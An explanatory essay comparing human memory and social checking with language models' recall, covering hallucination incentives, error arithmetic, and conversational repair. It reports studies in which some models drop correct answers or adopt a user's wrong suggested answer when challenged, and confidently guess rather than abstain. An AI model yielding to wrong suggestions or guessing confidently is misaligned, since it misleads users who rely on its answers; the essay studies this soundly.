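# Social verification and individual memory as sources of reliability in people and AI systems

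## The claim, and how a check removes errors

Social verification is any practice in which someone other than the author of a claim tests it and can get it corrected. Examples include an editor querying a date and a friend asking "are you sure?". In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) list some institutional forms: copyeditors reread, bookkeepers enter every sum twice, appellate courts review lower courts' decisions, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Recall, by contrast, means answering from memory alone.

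Individuals misremember a good deal, yet encyclopedias, journals and courts are fairly dependable. One explanation is that other people check what individuals say. The strong version of this claim is that such checking is the main source of human accuracy, so most of the reliability would disappear without it. The weak version is that checking adds something to a competence individuals already have. Few people would dispute the weak version. The strong version has larger consequences for artificial intelligence, because it suggests that an AI system that often errs when it works alone could become dependable with the right checks, even if its own memory did not improve.

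Researchers have measured people and AI systems on eight practices relevant to this claim: recall; repair, in which speakers fix a problem of hearing, understanding or fact in conversation; group discussion and voting; fact-checking a draft against outside sources; citation; peer review; mathematical proof, where a program can now check every step; and debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer before a less capable judge.

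### Knowing things through other people

Western philosophers long treated knowledge as something a person acquires alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* traces this habit to René Descartes, who sought truth through his own reasoning, and to John Locke, who refused to count "other men's opinions floating in one's brain" as knowledge. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take no one's word for it".

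The philosopher John Hardwig thought this ideal was unworkable. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from ordinary beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, which most people hold without having seen the evidence. Suppose A has evidence for a proposition and B has none, but B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B can then rationally believe it too, even if B could never follow A's evidence. Relying on A in this way is epistemic dependence. In Hardwig's view, people who always refused to do so would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred.

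Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. No single person could have done the work, and many of the paper's authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

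That is good evidence that people depend on one another for knowledge, but weaker evidence that they check one another. Hardwig observes that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy, which is hard to square with the Royal Society's motto, "take nobody's word for it". A patient who asks one doctor about another is still relying on someone's word, and the chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In Hardwig's account, checking happens mainly among peers, where bias or bad faith matters less because they can test an argument that a layperson could only accept or reject. A large body of knowledge may therefore rest on few checks, so long as competent people make them where errors are likely.

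Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's further thesis that someone who believes a proposition on another's word has no evidence for it. The dispute matters for the definition of knowledge but less for accuracy, since on either view that person will be right about as often as the people they trust.

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) proposes that a belief is justified when the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that the process tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman counts perception, remembering and good reasoning as reliable, and guesswork and wishful thinking as unreliable. This favours the weak claim, but Goldman calls memory only conditionally reliable, because it cannot yield a true belief if the belief it stored was false.

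In 1979, Goldman counted only processes inside the believer's head, though he admitted some hesitation about this. A 1999 book applied the same test to social practices. In *Systems-oriented social epistemology*, Goldman (2010) applied it to whole institutions, asking, for example, whether adversarial or inquisitorial courts are right more often.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that most of what even an individual knows comes from institutions. Students get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and classrooms, and they benefit from earlier scrutiny by trusting the people and institutions that passed on its results. Hila grants that institutions can also fail through malpractice or bad incentives.

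This inheritance makes the strong claim harder to test. Goldman's example of a memory is the belief that Lincoln was born in 1809. Someone who recalls the year correctly relies on memory, but also on whoever made sure the schoolbook had the right year. A test of unaided recall therefore measures other people's earlier checking along with memory. The same is true for AI systems that learn from edited books and reviewed papers, which Hila describes as transmitting information that people had already justified.

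### Why the question came up for AI

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. Scott Alexander describes the training process in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). The model starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and guesses the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After a wrong guess, training shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have given the right answer. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well and its parameters hold many facts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues call this parametric knowledge in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). For a language model, recall means answering from those parameters without documents or tools. Researchers also call this closed-book answering.

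Tool use gives a model information from outside itself. At the model's request, the surrounding software searches the web, opens a file or runs a program, then adds the result to the text the model continues from. The answer can still be wrong if the source is bad. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts how Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

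Critics call a model's confident falsehood a hallucination, and often use the word to contrast unreliable machines with reliable people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, questioned this contrast in May 2025. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he said the comparison depends on the measure, though he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". It also reports that he cited internal tests in which Claude, Anthropic's model, beat human participants on factual quizzes.

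Alexander replies by explaining why models hallucinate. Students who do not know an answer guess on a multiple-choice test, because a wrong guess isn't penalized. They rarely invent a whole essay about the cotton gin, because the likely embarrassment outweighs a tiny chance of marks. Models have the same incentive to guess, but embarrassment doesn't deter them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical analysis to reach a similar conclusion, that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as many exams do.

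Shao rejects the comparison, arguing that people spread falsehoods out of bias, motivated reasoning or an intent to deceive, while a model has no beliefs or aims that could explain its errors and no awareness that would let it catch them. By contrast, Alexander cites research in a post on Astral Codex Ten that found activity associated with deception inside a model while it hallucinated, and concludes that the model in some sense registers that it is guessing.

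How well a check works depends more on where errors fall than on what happens inside the system that makes them. Schneier and Sanders argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue and often come with an "I don't know". The models they described in January 2025 scattered mistakes across easy and hard topics alike and sounded equally confident throughout. An editor who studies the difficult passages and skims the rest would catch fewer of those mistakes. Models have changed a great deal since, but a practice that catches human errors well may still catch a machine's errors badly. Schneier and Sanders also mention asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a person would not tolerate.

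Much of this exchange relies on unequal comparisons. The critic compares a chatbot working alone with an author who has an editor, a library and a reputation to lose. Marchal and colleagues note that a human expert's credibility depends on peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. People taking Amodei's quizzes lack most of that support. The quizzes are a reasonable test of recall, but they don't show how the same people would do with a day, reference books and a colleague to read the result. Even the embarrassment in Alexander's story is social, since it depends on someone noticing. A fair comparison would give the person and the model equal support, whether both work alone or both have checkers and sources.

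### The arithmetic of checking

Let *e* be the share of claims in a text that are wrong. A checker's detection rate, *d*, is the share of real errors that the checker finds. If the author corrects everything the checker finds, the share still wrong is *e*(1 − *d*). Add another checker, whose successes and failures are independent of the first checker's, and the share still wrong becomes

*e*(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂).

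Suppose 10 of 100 claims are wrong, and two checkers each have a detection rate of 0.7. On average, the first finds 7 errors and leaves 3. The second finds 70% of those 3 and leaves 0.9, so two mediocre checkers raise the share of correct claims from 90% to just over 99%.

That result assumes that the two checkers miss errors independently. If the second checker misses exactly what the first one missed, all 3 of those errors remain. Errors that two checkers tend to share are called correlated errors. In general, the second detection rate in the formula has to be the rate at which the second checker catches errors that the first one missed. If that rate is 0.35 in the example, about 2 errors remain.

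Checkers who have never met can still have correlated errors, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to see. Suppose that 5 of the 10 errors are easy, with a detection rate of 0.95, and 5 are hard, with a rate of 0.45. The average rate is still 0.7, and one check still leaves 3 errors. But nearly all of them are hard, so later checks catch a smaller share of what remains.

| Number of checks | Errors left if all are equally easy to find | Errors left if half are easy and half hard | Errors left if every checker misses the same ones |
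|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 |

To measure a detection rate, an experimenter needs to know how many errors a text contains. The direct method is a planted-error test, in which the experimenter inserts known errors and counts how many a checker finds. In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya worked out an alternative for texts whose errors nobody has counted. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, then *c*/*b* estimates the first proofreader's detection rate. Dividing *a* by that rate gives an estimate of *ab*/*c* errors in all. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) explains that this method relies on the two readers' independence. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the estimated number of errors that both missed as (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*.

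Plus Magazine gives an example in which two readers find 32 and 23 errors, with 16 in common. The estimated total is 46. Together they found 39 different errors, so about 7 remain.

The method goes wrong when errors differ in difficulty. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions from a model with one fixed detection rate can be "extremely misleading" if the rate varies from misprint to misprint. According to *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a page from the volunteer book-proofreading project Distributed Proofreaders, the formula then underestimates how many errors remain. In the half-easy, half-hard example above, Pólya's formula would estimate that both readers missed about 0.4 errors, when the true figure is about 1.5. Two readers may agree closely because both are good or because both are finding the easy errors.

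### What false alarms cost

Checkers also flag some correct claims, and the share of correct claims they flag is the false alarm rate. Even a low rate can matter, because most texts contain far more correct claims than wrong ones. In the example, 90 of the 100 claims are correct, so a false alarm rate of 10% produces 9 mistaken flags alongside the 7 real finds, which means more than half of the checker's flags are wrong.

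The result depends on how the author treats flags. An author who looks up each flagged claim wastes time on 9 correct ones and ends with 3 errors. An author who accepts every flag, and so replaces the 9 correct claims with incorrect ones, ends with 12 errors, more than the 10 in the unchecked draft. At a detection rate of 0.7, accepting every flag adds more errors than it removes once the false alarm rate passes about 8%.

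Further checks produce a higher proportion of mistaken objections. An independent second checker with the same two rates finds about 2 more real errors and flags about 8 more correct claims, so roughly four in five of the new objections are mistaken. Someone must settle them using a source or better judgement than the checker's. Individual competence therefore matters during the checking as well as before it, and the strong claim cannot mean that people who know nothing would become accurate by reading one another's work.

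The final accuracy of a text can't show whether the strong or the weak claim is right. An encyclopedia with about 1 wrong statement in 100 might have started with 10 and had two good independent checkers remove most of them. It might also have started with 1.3, because its authors knew their subjects, and had one careless reader who caught 30% of the errors. The strong claim predicts something like the first history, while the weak claim allows the second. Telling them apart requires measuring *e* and *d* separately, and measuring *e* for people means asking them questions when they can't consult anyone or look anything up.

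## Recall without checking: people and language models

Most events in a person's life go unrecorded, so researchers usually can't check whether someone remembers them correctly. Two studies of memory for real events found different ways to check, and their results seem to differ widely.

### How accurate people are on their own

*A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) compared people's later accounts of 11 September 2001 with what the same people had written roughly a week after the attacks. Six questions were about personal circumstances, such as where they were, how they heard the news and whom they first spoke to about it. Others were about public facts, including the number of planes, the airlines and the whereabouts of President Bush. In all, 202 people answered the first survey and three more, after 11 months, about three years and about ten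 years.

After 11 months, 63% of the personal answers matched the first report. After ten years the figure was about 60%, so nearly all the change happened in the first year. People rarely said they had forgotten. After ten years, almost everyone still answered at least five of the six questions, and average confidence stayed above 4 on a 5-point scale. Confidence barely predicted consistency (a correlation of 0.07). One participant first reported learning of the attacks from the *Today* show. In all three later surveys, the same person said they had heard the news from a girl who came into the dormitory room.

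Consistency is only a stand-in for accuracy, because the first report may contain mistakes, and a person who saw the news on television and then heard it from a neighbour could correctly give either as the source. But the researchers knew the truth about the public facts, and average accuracy on those fell from 91% in the first week to 80% after 11 months, then stayed at about 81%.

News coverage and films helped to stop the decline. The share of people who knew where Bush was when he received the news fell from 90% to 60% in the first year. Three months before the third survey, Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* came out, with a long and much-discussed scene of Bush receiving the news in a classroom. In that survey, 90% of those who had seen the film answered correctly, as did 80% of those who had not. The two groups had scored almost the same before the film, and both kept most of the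 improvement seven years later. Fewer people saw another film, *United 93*. Among the 29 participants who did, the share who named United as one of the airlines rose from 59% to 76%, while it barely changed among the others. Participants chose what to watch, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the timing is consistent with the films having helped.

Errors about personal circumstances had no such remedy, and people repeated them more often than they corrected them. Of the inconsistent answers given after ten years, 43% repeated an inconsistent answer from the third year. People who talked more about the attacks did somewhat better on the public facts but no better on their own circumstances, probably because a friend can usually say how many planes there were but not who first phoned whom.

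In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) avoided the problem of missing records by staging the events that participants later recalled. One was a mask-fitting procedure that hospital employees had to attend, and the other was an audio-guided art tour designed for the study (Diamond, 2021, *How accurate is our memory?*). After delays of two days to two years, the 74 participants (Discover, *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*) described everything they could remember in their own words. The researchers split each description into details and compared every verifiable one with what had happened.

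Between 93% and 95% of those details were accurate, and the figure did not drop with age or delay, though 76% of the participants made at least one error. Memory scientists and other academics, given a description of the study, predicted that over half of the details would be wrong.

The Association for Psychological Science reports that the participants recalled at best about 25% of the experience. Someone who recalls 25 details out of 100 and gets one or two of them wrong has forgotten 75 and misremembered one or two. Only the misremembered details add to *e*, the share of claims that are wrong, because the person makes no claims about the forgotten ones.

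The distinction probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Diamond's participants could leave out whatever they weren't sure of, while Hirst's faced fixed questions and nearly always answered them. The day of the attacks also included many similar moments that people could confuse, such as several conversations and television screens. Diamond acknowledges that the staged events offered easy conditions, with no misleading information, leading questions or other events to confuse them with. A witness under cross-examination has a harder task. An error rate of 5–7% is therefore a reasonable estimate for free recall under good conditions, but not for answers to specific questions about a confusing day.

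### Remembering together

A second person might fill gaps and catch errors. To test this, psychologists compare a group that recalls something together to a nominal group, the same number of people working alone. They merge the nominal group's answers and count duplicates once. If one person recalls A, C and D and another recalls A, B, D and F, their pooled score is five items.

People who recall together usually remember more than one person alone, but less than the pooled total of the same number of people recalling separately. This shortfall is called collaborative inhibition. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, combined 185 results from 77 articles and found the effect robust.

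The leading explanation is retrieval disruption. People organise material in their own way as they learn it, and they rely on that organisation to recall it. Someone trying to list cities in the order of a past journey will lose their place if a partner recites them alphabetically. Laziness is a less likely cause, because stronger motivation did not remove the effect in experiments that Luo and colleagues cite.

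Groups also make fewer errors. In *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits*, Wei, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) had 252 students study 68 words in four categories, such as kitchen utensils. The lists left out the five most typical members of each category, which people tend to "remember" anyway. Half the students then recalled the words in pairs and half alone. In *Positive and negative effects of collaboration on suggestibility and false memory*, Rossi-Arnaud, Spataro and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller experiment by video call, with ten groups of three who worked together and ten nominal groups, whose members worked alone. Each list contained words related to a missing word. One included "sugar", "honey" and "cake" but not "sweet".

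| Experiment | Studied words recalled, pooled | Studied words recalled, together | Missing words falsely recalled, pooled | Missing words falsely recalled, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, pairs | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rossi-Arnaud and colleagues, groups of three | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

In Wei's experiment, these proportions come to about 41 right words and 7 wrong ones for a pooled pair, compared with 35 right and 3 wrong for a pair who talked. If only the typical words that the researchers had left out are counted as errors, wrong words made up about 15% of the pooled pair's list and 8% of the list from the pair who talked.

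The pooled figure of 35% exaggerates what one person would gain from finding a partner, because merging two lists keeps the errors of both. When Wei's students later took the test alone, each falsely recalled about 20% of the missing words. Talking pairs falsely recalled about 15%, which is about 5 percentage points better than a single person and 20 points better than the pooled lists.

Psychologists call this reduction error pruning. In the usual explanation, members hear one another's suggestions and reject the doubtful ones. But people may also keep uncertain memories to themselves when others are listening. To examine this, Rossi-Arnaud and colleagues counted the false words that one member accepted and the others then corrected. Adding those back raised the groups' average from about 2.6 to 3.65 of the 12 missing words, still well below the pooled average of 6.75. Open correction explains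 only about a quarter of the difference. It explains about half of another difference in the same experiment, in which groups accepted 3.5 of 15 misleading suggestions about a robbery story and the pooled individuals accepted 7.15.

Much of the remaining difference between groups and pooled individuals may come from caution. On a recognition test, Rossi-Arnaud's groups were no better than pooled individuals at telling studied words from unrelated new ones, but they said yes less often. Pooling contributes to this difference, because the pooled answer counts as yes if any one of the three people says yes.

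Working in pairs helped Wei's students keep errors out of a shared list, but it did not remove those errors from anyone's memory. When the students took the test alone after five minutes, two days or a week, those who had worked with a partner remembered slightly more of the studied words but produced about as many false ones as everyone else.

Conversation can also put errors into memory. In memory contagion, one person mentions something that didn't happen, nobody objects, and the others later recall it as part of the original event. Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which partners who discussed errors without correcting them made more errors on later tests.

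Arima, Yukihiro and Hattori (2018), in *Measuring shared knowledge with group false memory*, found a related effect among 121 Japanese students. Each student took a recognition test alone, joined a group of three or four to choose a keyword for each of six word lists, and then took the test again alone. False recognition of theme words missing from the lists rose from 53% to 67% when each list had a clear theme, and from 45% to 55% when the researchers had shuffled the words between lists. The task itself may have caused some of the rise, because a missing theme word makes a natural keyword and groups had reason to discuss it. There was also no comparison group that took the test twice without a discussion. The experiment is weak evidence that one person's false memory spreads to others, but it shows that discussing a list does not always remove errors.

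Arima and colleagues treat a group's false memory as an error that every member fails to detect. Such correlated errors make a second checker less useful. Word lists built around a missing word make them more likely, because the same associations lead most people to the same mistake. People recalling a list can only compare memories, whereas someone who solves a reasoning puzzle can show the others why the answer is right.

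### Why language models guess

A language model faces a fixed question even more often than Hirst's participants did, and its training gives it less reason to leave an answer blank. In the first stage of training, it cannot abstain, because it must assign probabilities to possible next tokens. After the words "she was born on", the text almost always continues with a date. If the right date appeared often in the training text, the model can reproduce it. If it appeared rarely or never, the best prediction is a typical-looking date, which will read naturally but probably be wrong.

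Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the exam-style grading that Kalai and colleagues describe discourages it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even at one chance in a hundred.

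A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the average score from guessing is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of three points, only above 75%. The model also needs a reasonable estimate of *p*, or it will abstain on the wrong questions.

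### An encyclopedia written from memory

Quizzes cover only the facts someone thought to ask about. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) instead had three language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from their parameters alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote roughly a million of them. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, and kept following the links in each new article.

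Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample, compared them with outside evidence, and labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient evidence". The researchers' software searched for this evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's wording could not influence the search. In a test sample, a human annotator agreed with about nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts. *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper from September (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the public audit covered 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects.

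Wikipedia covered 567 of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects that GPT-5-mini wrote about. The main result is that, for those 567, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. Saeed and Razniewski compare the 68.4% with scores of around 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. This comparison holds the articles to a stricter standard, because it counts every claim Wikipedia could not settle as a failure, whereas every MMLU question has an answer key.

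An undecidable claim may still be true. Researchers checked ten claims from GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society. Wikipedia supported four and left six undecided. The researchers then found support for five of those six on a selected set of other websites.

Readers can't assume that the undecidable claims are true, either. A checker needs a contradicting source to refute a claim, and few sources will contradict an invented detail about an obscure person. The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to about 32%. The March paper describes the shortfall as a problem of coverage rather than hallucination. The September paper is more cautious and more convincing. It says the evidence isn't enough to distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

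Support fell for less central subjects, from 94% of claims one link away from Vannevar Bush to 56% six links away, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%. GPT-5-mini may have produced many correct claims that Wikipedia omits, or it may have produced more false claims where nobody could catch them. The contradicted share also varied between tests, from 0.8% on a set of heavily edited Wikipedia subjects to 4.5% in an early trial of 500 articles.

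The early trial also tested whether a model can improve its recall without outside help. When GPT-5-mini wrote a fact sheet from memory before writing the article, the share of claims that were supported rose from 89.5% to 93.0%. When it was allowed more reasoning before it wrote, the share of correct claims among those Wikipedia could settle fell from 94.7% to 90.7%. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this drop to extra speculative detail.

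### How much is left for checkers to do

The strong claim, that most human reliability would disappear without checking, requires a high error rate before anyone checks. Diamond's 5–7% is too low. If checking reduces the errors in a draft from 6 claims in 100 to 1 in 100, accuracy rises from 94% to 99%, so most of the accuracy was there before checking. The strong claim therefore fails for people freely describing something they experienced themselves. It is more plausible for specific questions about second-hand facts, such as Bush's whereabouts, which 40% of Hirst's participants got wrong after a year.

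The last few percentage points of reliability matter in a long text, so an encyclopedia needs checkers even if its authors have good memories. If errors are independent, an account with 20 details has a 29% chance of being entirely correct when each detail is 94% reliable, and an 82% chance when each is 99% reliable.

In Diamond's study, people lost more to forgetting than to error. Checking does little to recover what they forgot, because a checker tests only what somebody has already said. People make up for forgetting with notes, archives and additional contributors. Part of an encyclopedia's advantage over a single author therefore comes from pooling and recording knowledge, which are social practices but not forms of verification.

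GPT-5-mini wrote a million articles without notes or contributors, so it has less need of such help than people do. However, the number of errors in those articles is unknown. Until someone settles the claims that have not been confirmed or refuted, the error rate could be as low as 1% or higher than 30%.

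## Conversational repair between people and with chatbots

A false memory can spread through a conversation when nobody objects to it. People have a standard way to object and correct the problem, called repair.

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses a large collection of recorded everyday talk to explain how repair works. It distinguishes signalling a problem from fixing it. A speaker who says "this year, I mean this quarter" does both. A listener who asks "who?" signals the problem and leaves the speaker to fix it. Sometimes a speaker searches for a name and a listener supplies it, and occasionally a listener both spots a mistake and corrects it.

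Speakers make most corrections themselves, partly because they get the first chance. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and they often wait a moment longer than usual, which gives the speaker time to notice the problem. When listeners do step in, they usually point to the problem and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the answer. In one recording, a boy counting aloud in a game of tag jumped from six to eleven. A playmate questioned this, and he said eleven again. Another child asked "Eleven?" and he changed it to seven.

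Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. Listeners who correct someone outright tend to soften it with a question or a joke, although adults seem to correct children more freely. Schegloff and colleagues explain the preference by arguing that anyone who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to reply, and people usually just reply. A listener may therefore notice an error and say nothing, which does no more for the accuracy of what people say than missing the error would.

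### Three ways to ask

Suppose Ana tells Ben, over the noise of a boiling kettle, that her cousin's flight gets in at six on Thursday. Ben says "Huh?", and Ana repeats the whole sentence. He still hasn't caught one part, so he asks "Whose flight?", and she says "My cousin's." Then he checks what he thinks she meant: "Six in the morning?" Ana says "No, the evening."

"Huh?" is an open request because it doesn't show which part of the remark caused the problem. "Whose flight?" asks about one part. "Six in the morning?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm or reject.

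Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, found these three types in all 12 languages they studied, which came from eight language families and included Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of informal conversation between relatives and friends, they counted 2,053 requests for repair, about one every 1.4 minutes, and 92% of the requests were of these three types.

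Listeners generally chose the most specific request they could. The researchers estimated that a request had a 39% chance of being open in ordinary conditions and a 78% chance when noise had interfered with the remark. If an earlier request had failed, the chance fell below 20%. A specific request takes the listener more effort to produce but saves the speaker from repeating everything. On average, the request and the answer together were no longer than the remark they repaired, so checking understanding is quick enough for people to do very often.

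Shared understanding does not guarantee truth. If Ana has misread the ticket, Ben now understands her claim correctly, but the claim is false. Repair removes a false claim only when somebody in the conversation knows better or starts to doubt it, so most of those 2,053 requests were probably not fact-checks. Leaving the correction to the speaker also works better for slips of the tongue than for false memories. The participant in Hirst's study who came to remember hearing about the 11 September attacks from a girl in the dormitory would probably have said yes if asked "Are you sure?"

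### Asking a model whether it is sure

Repair works well as a check on facts if a challenge leads people to change wrong answers and keep right ones. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, April 2026) measured how often five language models did each. It used 2,511 mathematical word problems with a definite answer and 2,600 with none. One unanswerable problem was to find the total number of crayons in 16 rows of −6 crayons each.

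Each conversation had four turns: the problem, the model's answer, a challenge and the model's response. The researchers tried three challenges on every answer. The first was "Are you sure?" The second asked whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct. The third suggested an answer that was always wrong: "Shouldn't it be 36?" The challenges roughly follow the human scale from open request to specific offer, although they question whether an answer is true, while people say "Huh?" only to find out what someone said.

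The ranges below for the answerable problems cover all three challenges, but the Mistral figure in the last column is the highest of the three.

| Model | First answers correct | Correct answers kept when challenged | Wrong answers corrected when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 12–24% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
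| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers and most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned many right ones. Claude corrected a somewhat larger share of its wrong answers than GPT-4o did, but it had only about 50 to correct, so its rate of 12–24% amounts to 6 to 12 problems.

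Spoiling a right answer has the same cost as accepting a false alarm, so a challenge helps only if the answer is likely enough to be wrong. If challenges correct a share *c* of wrong answers and spoil a share *l* of right ones, the chance that the answer is wrong must be greater than

*l*/(*c* + *l*).

When asked "Are you sure?", DeepSeek gave up about 43% of its right answers and corrected roughly two-thirds of its wrong ones. The question therefore helps only if the answer has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Only 5% of DeepSeek's first answers were wrong, so asking every time would cut its accuracy from 95% to about 57%. For Claude, the threshold is between about 7% and 15%, also above its error rate of 2%. Users gain from challenging these models only when they have some independent reason to doubt the answer, and in that case they have already done much of the checking themselves.

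The unanswerable problems tested whether models would start a repair themselves. Where a person might well ask "*minus* six crayons?", Claude multiplied 16 by −6 and answered −96. Even the best model, Phi-4, responded suitably to only 45% of these problems, and DeepSeek to 18%. Many of the unsuitable answers still mentioned that something was wrong with the problem. An automatic classifier, which was 75% accurate, put the share that did so between 42% for Phi-4 and 70% for Claude.

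A mistaken suggestion did the most damage on these problems. After "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600. It corrected 13% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% to 46% after the two neutral challenges. On answerable problems, Claude kept 98% of its right answers after the same suggestion. It adopted the suggestion mainly when it had no sound calculation of its own, which is when a user is likely to need help most. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt 36 on either set of problems, while Mistral moved towards it on both.

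All five models reproduced the form of repair by restating, explaining or changing an answer when challenged, but none reliably changed an answer only when the challenge was right. People also sometimes defend errors or yield to confident friends, and Lachenmaier and colleagues did not put the same challenges to them, so the size of any human advantage is unknown. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

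### Wrong turns in longer conversations

A misunderstanding does more harm if later answers build on it. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour if 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then reveals at most one more detail in each message. A model given only the number of snowballs and the hourly rate may answer three hours, and it has to change that to five once the user mentions the melting.

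Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed on average 39% worse when they received instructions in pieces over several messages. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models given all the pieces in one message scored about 95% as well as with the original wording. The models' best runs were only 16% worse in the longer conversations, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often guessed missing details, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on it after new information contradicted it.

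Restating everything at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59% when it received the details one by one, 77% when a final message then repeated them all, and 91% when it received the same list at the start. GPT-4o had the same facts in the last two cases, so the earlier exchanges were probably still making its answers worse.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the simulated users, who never correct a model's wrong assumptions. Models then often treat the user's next message as confirmation. That is reasonable by the conventions of human conversation, because people can usually correct a wrong assumption in their next turn, and seem to accept it if they carry on. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of what happens with attentive users. The objection matters less for users who don't notice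 the assumption or who let it pass, as people often do with one another.

Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on these models and found a 33% drop in accuracy. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

One remedy is to train models to wait or ask. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained small models on conversations in which the right response to an incomplete problem was to wait or ask for the missing detail. This made the models too reluctant to answer. In a second stage, the researchers trained each model to give its final answer in the longer conversation as it would have if it had received the whole problem in one message. On school mathematics, the trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-message performance.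 Evidently they could already solve the problems, and much of their earlier difficulty came from not asking before they answered.

Asking early cannot prevent every misunderstanding. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) presents Loci, a method for finding the faulty turn afterwards. Loci keeps a list of how the assistant interpreted each exchange. Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." When the user rejects the proposed flight, Loci assigns a probability to every other flight the user might want. Flights that fit more of the recorded interpretations generally get higher probabilities. Loci then calculates the chance that an interpretation is wrong by adding up the probabilities of the flights that interpretation rules out.

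Suppose three flights remain: a direct evening flight (probability 0.6), an evening flight with a stop (0.1), and a morning flight with a stop (0.3). The interpretation "before 6 p.m." excludes both evening flights, so it has a 0.7 chance of being wrong. If the assistant also recorded "direct only", that interpretation excludes both flights with a stop, so it has a 0.4 chance of being wrong. Loci deletes an interpretation when its chance of being wrong is high, asks the user to confirm it when the chance is moderate, and otherwise keeps it. Asking the user to confirm is the same kind of request as Ben's "Six in the morning?"

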